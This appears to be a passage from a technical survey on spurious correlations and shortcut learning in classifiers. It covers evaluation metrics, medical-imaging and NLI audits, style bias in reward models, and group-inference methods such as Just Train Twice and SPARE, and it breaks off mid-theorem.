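Worst-group accuracy doesn't show why a model does badly on a group. The network that ignores gender scores only 68.2% on this measure because it is poor at recognising blond hair.

Minority-group accuracy covers all the groups in which the spurious feature disagrees with the label, and it depends heavily on how one combines them. In CelebA, 98% of minority-group examples are women who are not blond, so pooling all the examples gives 94.2%, while averaging the two groups' accuracies gives 71.2%.

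Average group accuracy gives every group the same weight. It estimates how accurate the model would be if the spurious feature carried no information about the label and all labels were equally common. But it is the same for both networks in the table, so it cannot by itself show whether a network relies on the spurious feature.

The unbiased accuracy gap is a model's ordinary average accuracy minus its average group accuracy. It estimates how much of the model's score depends on the mix of groups in the data, which helps predict how the score will change if that mix changes. But the gap includes the effect of rare labels as well as the shortcut, so a network that did not rely on gender would still have a gap of 10.2 points here.

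The last kind of measure counts only errors towards the class that the feature suggests. Mulchandani and Kim call these spurious misclassifications. If a feature accompanies class *c*<sub>1</sub> in training, and the test examples belong to class *c*<sub>2</sub> but contain the feature, the rate is

$$P(\hat{y} = c_1 \mid y = c_2,\; a = a_{c_1})$$

where *ŷ* is the model's answer and *a*<sub>c1</sub> is the feature value that accompanies *c*<sub>1</sub>. With two labels this adds nothing, since every error goes to the other class. With more labels it can separate a shortcut from a core feature that the model has learned badly, which Mulchandani and Kim argue worst-group accuracy cannot do.

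Suppose two models with ten classes each get 60% of the conflicting examples right. One spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, so it assigns about 4.4% of the examples to the class that the spurious feature suggests. The other assigns 35% of them to that class, which is much stronger evidence of a shortcut despite the equal accuracy.

Some classes are easy to confuse even without a shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim measure how often their network labels photographs of dog sleds as skis. A tester should compare this rate with the rate for dog sleds photographed without the snow and trees that the two classes share. Otherwise, the tester could mistake an ordinary resemblance between the classes for a shortcut.

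### Pneumothorax with and without chest drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports an early audit of the chest-drain shortcut. The audit used a network that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14, which contains 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. A radiologist then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set for drains, and 80% had one.

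They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The share of positive answers that were right was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. The network therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since a patient with a drain is already receiving treatment and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

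The overall AUC of 0.87 doesn't quite match the AUCs for the two kinds of case. If both kinds were compared with the same disease-free images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two, which is 0.91. The comparison images or the shares of each kind of case must have differed in some way that the paper does not explain, so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its exact size.

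This audit meets some of the premises better than others. A radiologist checked for drains, and the comparison stays within one class. But the disease labels came from written reports, and some images labeled positive were taken after treatment. The size of the pneumothorax may also differ between cases with and without drains, and a small one is harder to see.

*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* later tested CheXNet, the published classifier that the audited network reproduced, on X-rays from another source and sorted the cases by size. CheXNet did poorly on cases without drains in every size group, and its performance rose notably as the share of cases with drains increased, so small cases alone can't account for the gap.

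Other studies come close to providing a control model. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* used 3,062 X-rays, of which 760 showed a pneumothorax. Established algorithms trained only on public data reached an AUC of at most 0.778, and in some subgroups the drains left them unable to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Another algorithm, trained on fewer images but with the edge of the collapsed lung marked on them, reached an AUC of 0.877 and had a significantly smaller bias towards drains.

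*Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded all images with drains and reported AUCs above 0.94. Evidently, pneumothoraces can be detected without drains, at least in those images. The comparison with 0.77 is loose because the patients, networks and annotations all differed.

### Screening for shortcuts in text, then editing

Ravuru and Srivastava (*UNMASK*, 2026) tested the same models first by comparing groups and then by editing, so their results show how often the two methods disagree. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MultiNLI. An automatic search had found ten patterns in the data that predict a label. For example, a negation word in the second sentence suggests contradiction, and a large number of words shared by the two sentences suggests entailment.

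For each pattern, they took the training examples that contain it but do not have the label it suggests. They measured how often the network nevertheless gave that label, and compared this with the rate among examples without the pattern. A two-proportion *z*-test then checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{r_{\text{present}} - r_{\text{absent}}}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{present}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{absent}}}\right)}}$$

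Here *r* is the rate of answers with the suggested label, *n* is the number of examples, and *p̂* is that rate across both sets combined. All ten patterns passed this test for both networks.

Ravuru and Srivastava then had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the label. They counted a pattern as confirmed if the edit significantly lowered the network's probability for the label the pattern suggested, by more than three percentage points on average. This confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, four of the ten patterns that looked like shortcuts in the group comparison were not confirmed.

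A failure to confirm reliance is not always evidence against it. The only pattern that failed for both networks was a word like "always" in the first sentence together with one like "never" in the second. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than the 6.7 points for another pattern that was confirmed for BERT. But the unconfirmed pattern had only 27 edited pairs, compared with 75 for the other. Ravuru and Srivastava interpret the result as a real absence of reliance, although they estimate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It seems safer to call this case undecided.

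Their results on film reviews show a different problem. Eight patterns passed the group comparison for BERT, but editing confirmed none of them, with an average change of 0.67 points. The patterns were words such as "superb" and "stupid", which help to make a review positive or negative, so they are closer to core features than to spurious ones. The reviews also average about 231 words, so an edit that preserves the opinion leaves plenty of other evidence for it. A group comparison can't show whether a feature is spurious, because it works the same way for any feature that predicts the label.

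The edits also have limits. A human reviewer checked 100 of them and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. When a sentence pair contained several patterns, the language model tried to remove them all at once, so the measured change is an upper bound on what any single pattern contributes.

### Reward models that prefer style to substance

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model should score the better of two answers higher. If the better answers in its training data also tend to be longer or more elaborately formatted, it may learn to reward length and formatting.

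RM-Bench tests for this with about 1,330 prompts. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt comes with a good and a bad answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. Pairing every good version with every bad version gives nine comparisons. The good answer has the more elaborate style in three of them ("Easy"), the styles match in three ("Normal"), and the bad answer has the more elaborate style in three ("Hard"). As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that judges content should do well on all three groups, while one that uses length or formatting should do well on Easy and poorly on Hard.

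The Easy and Hard comparisons use the same prompts, so a difference between their scores can't come from different prompts or topics, but it could still come from content that the longer versions add.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report scores for five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They also built a second test, Arena-StyleConflict, from a public collection of human votes, using pairs in which style favours the answer people rejected. The columns headed "edited" give the results after the researchers changed the models to depend less on length, formatting and similar attributes.

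| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | Hard, edited | Arena-StyleConflict | Arena, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 66.9% | 22.9% | 39.7% |
| GRM-3B | 48.9% | 54.1% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 55.4% | 20.3% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 63.9% | 50.7% | 69.6% |
| GRM-8B | 50.9% | 63.9% | 34.1% | 45.2% |
| mean | 52.5% | 60.8% | 32.8% | 50.8% |

The average accuracy of 52.5% on the Hard comparisons is barely better than guessing, which would give 50%. This alone doesn't prove that the models rely on style, since the content might be difficult to judge. The 32.8% on the second test is stronger evidence, because difficulty alone pushes accuracy towards 50%, not below it. Something must be drawing these models towards the rejected answer. Style could be the cause, but so could mistaken human votes, which may be more common in pairs where people preferred the plainer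 answer.

The edited models help decide between these explanations. A reward model of this kind computes its score by multiplying an internal description of the answer by a list of weights. Liu, Miao and colleagues estimated how the description changes with an attribute such as length, and reduced the part of the weights that points in the direction of that change. They chose which attributes to correct for each test without using the labels for which answers were better. Accuracy rose for every model on both tests, which suggests that style contributed to the errors.

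The reliance also affected language models trained with these scores. Training one small language model with the original Mistral-7B reward model lengthened its average answer from 274 to 331 words. With the edited reward model, the average was 285 words, and an independent judge rated the quality slightly higher.

### Why the absence of a drop doesn't prove the absence of reliance

A drop in accuracy on minority examples is evidence that a model relies on the spurious feature, but a model can rely on the feature without showing a drop. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, point out that many methods assume a model influenced by a spurious correlation will fail where the correlation is absent, but that this is not guaranteed.

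Accuracy changes only when an answer changes, so a network can rely on a spurious feature without a large drop in accuracy. In CelebA, gender shifted the scores of blond people by about 1.3 standard deviations of the noise, which lowered accuracy by 41.9 points. If another dataset showed hair so clearly that the scores of blond women lay four standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold, the same shift would lower accuracy only from almost 100% to 99.7%. The network would rely on gender exactly as much as before, and the larger drop would return on blurred photographs. A tester can avoid this problem by measuring changes in the model's probabilities, as Ravuru and Srivastava do, or by including examples whose core features are hard to detect.

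Minority examples may also be easier than the others. If the blond men in a test set all had very light hair, that could offset the effect of the misleading cue. A within-class comparison would then show no gap, just as it shows too large a gap when the minority examples are harder. Having too few minority examples, or ones the model has memorised, can also hide a drop.

The test may also lack examples that conflict with the cue. RewardBench is the most widely used test of reward models, and according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), scores on it are close to the maximum. But in its mathematics questions, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box and the rejected answer does not. A reward model that just gave boxed answers higher scores would do well on these questions, so a high score doesn't rule out a preference for formatting.

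Worst-group accuracy and other group comparisons cover only the groups that someone has listed. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that medical audits usually divide images by recorded attributes, so they miss failures connected with properties of the image signal that hospital records don't contain.

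## Finding minority examples when nobody has labelled them

Every test described so far starts from groups already listed. Most methods for finding minority examples without such a list assume that a network learns the spurious feature earlier or more easily than the core feature. A network that has learned little else will fail mostly on examples where the spurious feature doesn't help, so the examples it gets wrong are likely to be minority examples.

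### Easy features come first

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption by swapping which of two features a network had to predict. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each digit usually has its own colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, each kind of object usually has its own kind of image damage, such as noise. They trained networks to predict one feature while the other matched it in 99% of the training images, then tested the networks on balanced subsets.

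| Feature to predict | Accompanying feature | Accuracy after correlated training | Accuracy after uncorrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| digit | colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| damage | object | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| object | damage | 22.7% | 80.0% |

The correlation between digit and colour is equally strong in both directions, but it does serious harm only when the accompanying feature is easier to learn than the target. When a network had to predict digits, its loss on majority images soon fell to nearly zero, while its loss on conflicting images first rose and began to fall only later. When it had to predict colours, the loss curves for the two groups were almost the same.

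*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) reports a similar asymmetry in medical images. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned which source an X-ray came from, but one trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of learning about pneumonia.

Nam and colleagues call a correlation "malignant" if it lowers accuracy on a balanced subset, and "benign" if it does not. Their method needs no group labels, but users must believe that the correlation is malignant and that the training data contain some examples that conflict with it. If the spurious feature is weak or hard to learn, it causes few errors early in training, so these methods find few of the conflicting examples.

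### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side. The first is meant to rely on the shortcut as much as possible, and the second is meant to learn from the examples the first gets wrong.

The first network uses a loss called generalised cross-entropy. If *p* is the probability that it gives to the correct label, the loss is

$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

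As *q* approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −ln *p*. For larger *q*, each example's effect on the parameters is its effect under cross-entropy multiplied by *p<sup>q</sup>*, which is small when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Under cross-entropy, an example with *p* = 0.01 has about ten times as much effect on the correct label's score as one with *p* = 0.9. With *q* = 0.5, the two effects are about equal. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) describes the loss as ignoring examples for which the network's current rule doesn't work. If a network starts out using colour, training with this loss therefore does little to make it learn anything else.

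The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy (CE), with each example weighted by

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

where *f<sub>B</sub>* is the first, biased network and *f<sub>D</sub>* is the second. Suppose that the second network is still undecided and gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the biased network gives it 0.05, the weight is 0.81. If the biased network gives it 0.99, the weight is 0.014. The first example then counts almost 60 times as much as the second. There is no fixed list of minority examples in this method, since the weights change as both networks learn.

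The special loss was essential in these experiments. On Colored MNIST, the full method raised accuracy on the balanced subset from 50.3% to 74.0%. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the second network reached only 49.9%. The first network, trained this way, had learned enough about digits to classify about half of the conflicting images correctly, so its errors no longer reliably identified them.

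### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler procedure in 2021:

1. Train an identification model with ERM, but only for a small number of epochs *T*. An epoch is one pass through the training data.
2. Collect the error set *E*, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in *E* λ times and every other example once.
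4. Train the final model on this set with ERM.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to minimising

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(f(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(f(x), y)$$

The identification model uses an ordinary loss, and its short training keeps it from learning the harder examples. If it trained for too long, it could fit every image, and the error set would be empty. The best settings were 60 epochs and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, and one epoch and λ = 50 on CelebA, which has far more images. Liu and colleagues chose these settings with a validation set that had group labels.

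The error set must also stay fixed for long enough. When the researchers recomputed it from the final model's mistakes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs, 72.1% with updates every 20, and 88.6% with updates every 50. One likely reason is that a minority image drops out of the set once the model classifies it correctly, and the model can then go back to misclassifying it.

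In a 2021 comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.6% for ERM, 78.0% for Learning from Failure and 86.7% for Just Train Twice. A method that used the group label of every training image reached 91.4%.

### Environment Inference for Invariant Learning

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, approached the problem through invariant learning. Methods of this kind assume that the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and look for features that have the same relationship to the label in each one. For a model's internal description Φ(*x*) of an input, the condition is

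$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_2]$$

for every description *h* and every pair of environments. When nobody has recorded the environments, Creager and colleagues look for a split of the data that violates this condition as much as possible:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and keep it fixed.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 or 2, and adjust these probabilities until the reference model is as inconsistent as possible between the two.
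3. Train a new model with a method that uses the two environments as if someone had labelled them.

To measure inconsistency in step 2, they multiply the reference model's scores by a number *w*, set to 1, and calculate how fast the loss in each environment would change if *w* changed. A large rate of change means the model is too confident or not confident enough in that environment.

In Waterbirds, a reference model that uses only the background classifies 4,555 training images correctly and 240 incorrectly, so its best confidence is 95%. Each correctly classified image pulls *w* upward with strength 0.147, and each misclassified image pulls it downward with strength 2.80. Over the whole training set, each total is about 671, so they cancel out. The pull within each environment is largest when one environment contains all the correctly classified images and the other contains all the misclassified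 ones, which is the split between majority and minority groups.

With two labels, the same reasoning applies to any reference model, because a smaller *w* lowers the loss on an image exactly when the model misclassifies it. So in principle, the best split separates the examples the model misclassifies from the rest, as in Just Train Twice. Creager and colleagues split the data this way in a simplified version of their method, which they used for online comments. On Waterbirds, their main version put most of the minority images in the same environment, and it worked better when the reference model was not fully trained.

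They also showed that Environment Inference fails when the reference model learns shape instead of colour. In their coloured digits, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images. The researchers flipped a share of the labels at random, which made shape a less reliable guide. With 25% of labels flipped, the reference model learned colour, and the final model reached 68.4% on test images where the colour correlation was reversed. ERM reached 13.8%, and the maximum possible was 75%. With fewer than 10% flipped, ERM learned shape and did well, but Environment Inference failed. It worked at every noise level when the researchers programmed the reference model to use colour, so the failure came from what the reference model had learned. A network that uses only shape makes its mistakes on the images with flipped labels, and those mistakes contain no information about colour.

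### Clusters of early outputs

An error set misses every minority example that the identification model gets right. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) uses the network's outputs instead of its errors. Its method, SPARE, trains a network for a few epochs and then groups the examples of each class into clusters with similar outputs. It chooses the number of clusters using a standard measure of how well separated they are. During the final training, it draws examples from small clusters more often than from large ones.

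The method rests on an analysis of a simple network with two layers, in which every input is the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. Early in training, the effect of each feature on the output grows steadily, at a rate proportional to

$$\|v_c\|^2 \, \frac{n_c}{n} \;\text{ for the core feature}, \qquad \|v_s\|^2 \, \frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n} \;\text{ for the spurious feature}$$

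Here ‖*v*‖ is the strength of a feature, *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of examples in class *c*, and *n<sub>c,s</sub>* and *n<sub>c',s</sub>* are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature in class *c* and in the other class, *c'*.

The next table illustrates this with the group sizes in Waterbirds. It assumes that ‖*v*‖² is twice as large for the background as for the bird, and it leaves out the noise and a term that is constant within each class. A positive number means that the output is pushed towards the correct label.

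| Group | Push from the bird | Push from the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird, land | +0.77 | +1.44 | +2.20 |
| landbird, water | +0.77 | −0.36 | +0.40 |
| waterbird, land | +0.23 | −1.44 | −1.20 |
| waterbird, water | +0.23 | +0.36 | +0.60 |

Within each class, the two backgrounds lead to clearly different outputs. But only waterbirds on land have a negative total, which puts them in the wrong class. Landbirds on water are classified correctly on average, so an error set would miss many of them, even though their outputs are far from those of landbirds on land.

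In 2024, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues compared several ways of finding the groups. They kept the final training method the same, so the differences in accuracy come mainly from how well each method found the groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% with groups from GEORGE, an older method that clusters a network's internal representations at the end of training. It was 83.5% with groups from Environment Inference, 87.6% with SPARE's groups, and 89.9% with the true group labels.

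### Distance from the class centre

*Let Samples Speak* works on the internal descriptions of a network that has finished training. It computes the average description, or centre, of each class and measures

$$d(x) = \|x - C_y\|^2 - \|x - C_{\text{other}}\|^2$$

where *C<sub>y</sub>* is the centre of the example's own class and *C*<sub>other</sub> is the nearest centre of another class. A positive *d* means that the example lies closer to the other class, and the method assigns it to the minority.

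Its theoretical model shows when this works. Let the description consist of a core feature *y*, which is −1 or +1, a spurious feature *Ba* and noise. The value *a* is also −1 or +1 and agrees with *y* in a share ρ of the examples, and *B* is the strength of the spurious feature. The two class centres are mirror images, which simplifies the distance to

$$d(x) = -4\left[1 + (2\rho - 1)B^2 \, a y\right]$$

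If *a* agrees with *y*, this is always negative. If they disagree, it is positive only when (2ρ − 1)*B*² > 1. With 95% agreement, *B* must be above 1.05, so the spurious feature only has to be slightly stronger than the core feature. With 60% agreement, *B* must be above 2.2.

The rule amounts to a simple classifier that assigns each example to the nearest class centre, and the minority examples are the ones it misclassifies. The perfect separation in the model also depends on every example having an equally clear core feature. In real data, an unusual or badly lit bird can lie near the wrong centre whatever its background.

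The evidence that the method finds the right groups on Waterbirds is indirect. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% when the researchers used the groups to correct the network's descriptions, but 74.0% when they replaced the groups' members with random examples. The uncorrected network's was 72.6%.

### Comparison data and a few labels

The methods so far treat whatever a network learns easily as spurious. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, add a second source of evidence, a comparison data set with a different mix of groups. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier whose output *ŝ* should predict the label in the training data but have a different relationship to it in the comparison data. It maximises

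$$I(y; \hat{s}) + \gamma \, \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat{s}) \,\|\, P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

The first term is the mutual information between *ŝ* and the label, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The number γ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

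In Waterbirds, the validation set can serve as comparison data. If *ŝ* is the type of bird, it determines the label completely in both sets, so the second term is zero. If *ŝ* is the background, the second term is 0.37, because the background predicts the label differently in the two sets. A bird on a water background is a waterbird 85% of the time in the training set but only 22% of the time in the validation set, and the proportion also differs for land backgrounds. A large enough γ therefore makes the classifier learn the background.

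Han and Zou point out that the comparison data don't need labels and can come from resampling the training set unevenly. But the resampling has to change the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, and someone who doesn't know the spurious feature can't be sure that it does. The share of each label should also stay the same, or the core feature would look partly spurious too. Suppose a network recognises birds with 90% accuracy, and waterbirds make up 23% of the training set and 50% of the comparison set. The chance that a bird classified as a waterbird really is one then rises from 73% to 90%.

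Another approach starts with a few labels for the spurious feature. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022), by Nam, Kim and others, trains a model on these labelled examples to predict the feature, then uses the model's predictions for the rest of the data. Han and Zou consider the need for these labels a disadvantage.

A predictor trained to recognise backgrounds on labelled photographs from the Waterbirds training set could learn to recognise birds instead, but the experiments with exchanged features suggest that this risk is small when the spurious feature is the easier one to learn. In those experiments, the correlation with digits barely affected the networks that predicted colour. Labelling enough examples of each background also takes little work. A random sample of 100 training images would contain about 26 water backgrounds, but only about one waterbird on land.

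### How pure the found sets are

For each data set, Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to compare their error set with the group on which an ordinary ERM network did worst. Recall is the share of that group that the error set contains, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to that group. The sizes in the last column follow from the other figures and the training set sizes.

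| Data set | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Share of training data | Size of error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | about 257 |
| CelebA | blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | about 14,000 |
| MultiNLI | neutral pairs with a negation word | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | about 63,000 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | about 30,000 |

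CivilComments is a collection of online comments with the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic", and its spurious features are mentions of eight demographic groups.

On Waterbirds, a recall of 87.5% means that the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. If these 49 images are 19.1% of the error set, the set had about 257 images. Liu and colleagues also give each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. From these ratios, one can calculate how many images in the error set came from each of the other groups, apart from small rounding errors.

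| Group | Training images | Enrichment | In the error set | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbird, land | 3,498 | 0.02 | about 4 | 0.1% |
| landbird, water | 184 | 6.97 | about 69 | 37% |
| waterbird, land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 87.5% |
| waterbird, water | 1,057 | 2.40 | about 136 | 13% |

The error set's precision of 19.1% for the worst group, waterbirds on land, is close to the 23% that a model using only the background would produce. The set contains about 118 images from the two minority groups, which is about half of all minority images but only 46% of the set. More than half of the set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer.

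Liu and colleagues think that these waterbirds are there because their label is rare. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a network that has trained briefly is biased towards "landbird". The table of early outputs also supports this explanation, since the bird affects the output much less for waterbirds than for landbirds.

The effect is stronger in CelebA, where about three quarters of the error set are blond women. The rows for non-blond men and women may have been swapped by mistake. The reported enrichment is 0.32 for the men and 0.01 for the women, but a network that relies on gender should make more mistakes on the women. The four groups' shares of the error set also add up to 100.1% if the two figures are exchanged, compared with 99.2% as printed.

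On CivilComments, the rare label explains nearly all of the enrichment. Toxic comments have an enrichment between 8.48 and 8.58 for all eight demographic groups, while non-toxic comments are below 0.1. The identification model must have called almost every comment non-toxic, so its error set consists almost entirely of toxic comments. Liu and colleagues mention that balancing the two labels works about as well on this task as a method with full group labels.

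Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues also tested four methods on data without a planted shortcut. They used Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, and labelled the backgrounds of insects and frogs by hand. Environment Inference found 78.8% of the minority examples, Just Train Twice 82.6%, GEORGE 85.4% and SPARE 92.8%. Recall alone can make a method look better than it is, because a very large set will include many minority examples even if most of its members belong to the majority.

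### Swapping and removing examples

An error set that includes examples from outside the minority groups may still be good for training. Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by removing all waterbirds on water from the set before the second training run. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, even though the background in those images helps a model identify the bird.

The group counts suggest why. With λ = 100, the new training set contains each image in the error set 100 times. Waterbirds then make up about 67% of the images with water and 56% of those with land, compared with 85% and 1.6% before, so upweighting has almost removed the correlation. If the error set did not include the waterbirds on water, the same λ would make waterbirds only 13% of the images with water and still 56% of those with land. The correlation would be reversed, and the final model could learn the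 opposite shortcut.

A pure set can therefore be worse for training than an impure one. When Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight all the minority examples and only those, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. Upweighting the impure error sets instead gave 86.7% and 81.1%.

In another test, they replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the particular images mattered little as long as each group's share of the set stayed the same.

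Coarser exchanges lowered worst-group accuracy more. In one version, the researchers replaced the majority images in the set with random majority images, regardless of which of the two majority groups they came from, and accuracy fell considerably. Most majority images show landbirds on land, so the number of waterbirds on water would have fallen from roughly 136 to about 32. Replacing the minority images with random minority images lowered accuracy much less.

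These results make it hard to judge a set of suspected minority examples by the accuracy of a model trained on it. Higher accuracy may mean that the set contains more conflicting examples, or that it happens to correct an imbalance between the labels.

### From an error set to the name of a shortcut

An auditor usually wants to know what the shortcut is, but an error set doesn't identify it. Looking for what the images in the set have in common is the obvious approach, but it would be misleading on Waterbirds. About 205 of the 257 images in the error set (80%) have a water background, compared with 26% of the training set, so the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model performs poorly on water backgrounds in general.

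The pattern becomes clear when the auditor compares errors with correct answers within each label. Among misclassified waterbirds, 26% are on land, compared with less than 1% of correctly classified ones. Among misclassified landbirds, 95% are on water, compared with 3% of correctly classified ones. An auditor who looked at 50 misclassified and 50 correctly classified waterbirds would expect to see about 13 on land in the first group and probably none or one in the second.

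The next table gives the share of examples that the identification model got wrong, calculated from the enrichment figures.

| Label | Spurious feature agrees | Spurious feature disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| waterbird | 13% | 87.5% |
| landbird | 0.1% | 37% |
| blond | 47% | 95% |
| contradiction | 6% | 41% |
| neutral | 33% | 67% |
| entailment | 22% | 35% |

For sentence pairs, a negation word agrees with "contradiction" and disagrees with the other two labels. MultiNLI has the least pure error set of the four, but its error rates still show that negation words make the identification model more likely to predict "contradiction". If a third of the pairs are neutral, about 6% of the misclassified neutral pairs contain a negation word, compared with 1.5% of the correctly classified ones. An auditor would hardly notice this difference by reading, but a program that counted words in both sets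 would find it easily.

On CivilComments, by contrast, the error set has high recall and looks strongly enriched, but the identification model got about 96% of toxic comments wrong regardless of which group they mentioned, so comparing errors with correct answers within the toxic class would reveal nothing about demographic terms. Enrichment and recall for the worst group don't reliably indicate whether an error set can help someone identify a shortcut.

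Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues used this method to find a shortcut that nobody had planted in Restricted ImageNet, a dataset of photographs. They looked for clusters in which the network often confused one class with another, and noticed that it labelled many frogs as insects. When they compared the two clusters of insect images, they saw that one was full of green leaves. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, showed that the network still used the leaves at the end of training. The clusters narrowed the search, but people recognised the leaves and judged them to be a spurious feature.

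That decision requires knowing the task. *Let Samples Speak* presents heat maps that highlight hair for the original CelebA network and the face for the corrected one, and it treats hair as the bias. But in its main CelebA experiment, hair colour is the label. The maps may come from another experiment in which the researchers swapped the roles of hair colour and gender. The training data alone aren't enough to decide whether a feature like hair is the bias, as the next section explains.

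If there are several shortcuts, the error set may mainly reflect one of them, depending on when the first training run stops. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues tested this by applying Just Train Twice to UrbanCars, where both the background and an object beside the car correlate with the label. When the identification model was trained for one epoch, the final model lost 8 points of accuracy if the background was misleading and 13 if the object was. When it was trained for two epochs, the losses were 23 and 5 points. An auditor should therefore compare error sets from several stopping points.

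The identification model also differs from the model under audit. It is trained only briefly, or with a loss that exaggerates its biases, so its errors show which features are easy to learn from these data. The finished network may rely on those features less. Once the auditor has identified a possible shortcut, such as green leaves, editing the leaves out of some photographs can show whether the finished network still relies on them.

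## Why the data alone cannot say which feature is the shortcut

Suppose an auditor receives 1,000 images of coloured digits, each with one of two labels. The label agrees with the digit's shape in 75% of the images and with its colour in 90%, and the two kinds of disagreement occur independently. Nobody has told the auditor whether the label is supposed to describe shape or colour.

| Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Images | If shape is the core feature | If colour is the core feature |
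|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 675 | majority | majority |
| yes | no | 75 | minority | majority, mislabelled |
| no | yes | 225 | majority, mislabelled | minority |
| no | no | 25 | minority, mislabelled | minority, mislabelled |

If shape is the core feature, the minority examples are the 100 images whose colour disagrees with the label; if colour is, they are the 250 images whose shape disagrees. Only 25 images are in both sets. The core feature determines the correct label by definition, so any image whose core feature disagrees with its label is mislabelled. Each of the 300 images in the two middle rows is therefore a minority example under one interpretation and a labelling mistake under the other.

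The counts fit both interpretations equally well. Someone could have produced them by choosing a shape with a coin toss, recording the matching label 75% of the time, and then choosing a colour that matches the label 90% of the time. They could also have chosen a colour with a coin toss, recorded the matching label 90% of the time, and then chosen a shape that matches the label 75% of the time. Images in which only the shape agrees with the label make up 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5% of the data either way, and the other three rows are also the same.

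The difference between a core and a spurious feature appears only when the data change. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in just 10% of new images. If shape is the core feature, a model that follows colour will be right 10% of the time, and a model that follows shape will be right 75% of the time. If colour is the core feature, the model that follows colour will be right 90% of the time, and the one that follows shape 10%.

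### The impossibility theorem

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that the same ambiguity exists in any data set of inputs and labels. They consider data pooled from several environments, such as hospitals, with no record of where each example came from. Their invariant features *X<sub>v</sub>* are the direct causes of the label, which correspond to core features here, and *X<sub>s</sub>* are the spurious ones. The theorem states that for any such joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*), there is another division into invariant features *X′<sub>v</sub>* and spurious features *X′<sub>s</sub>* with two properties:

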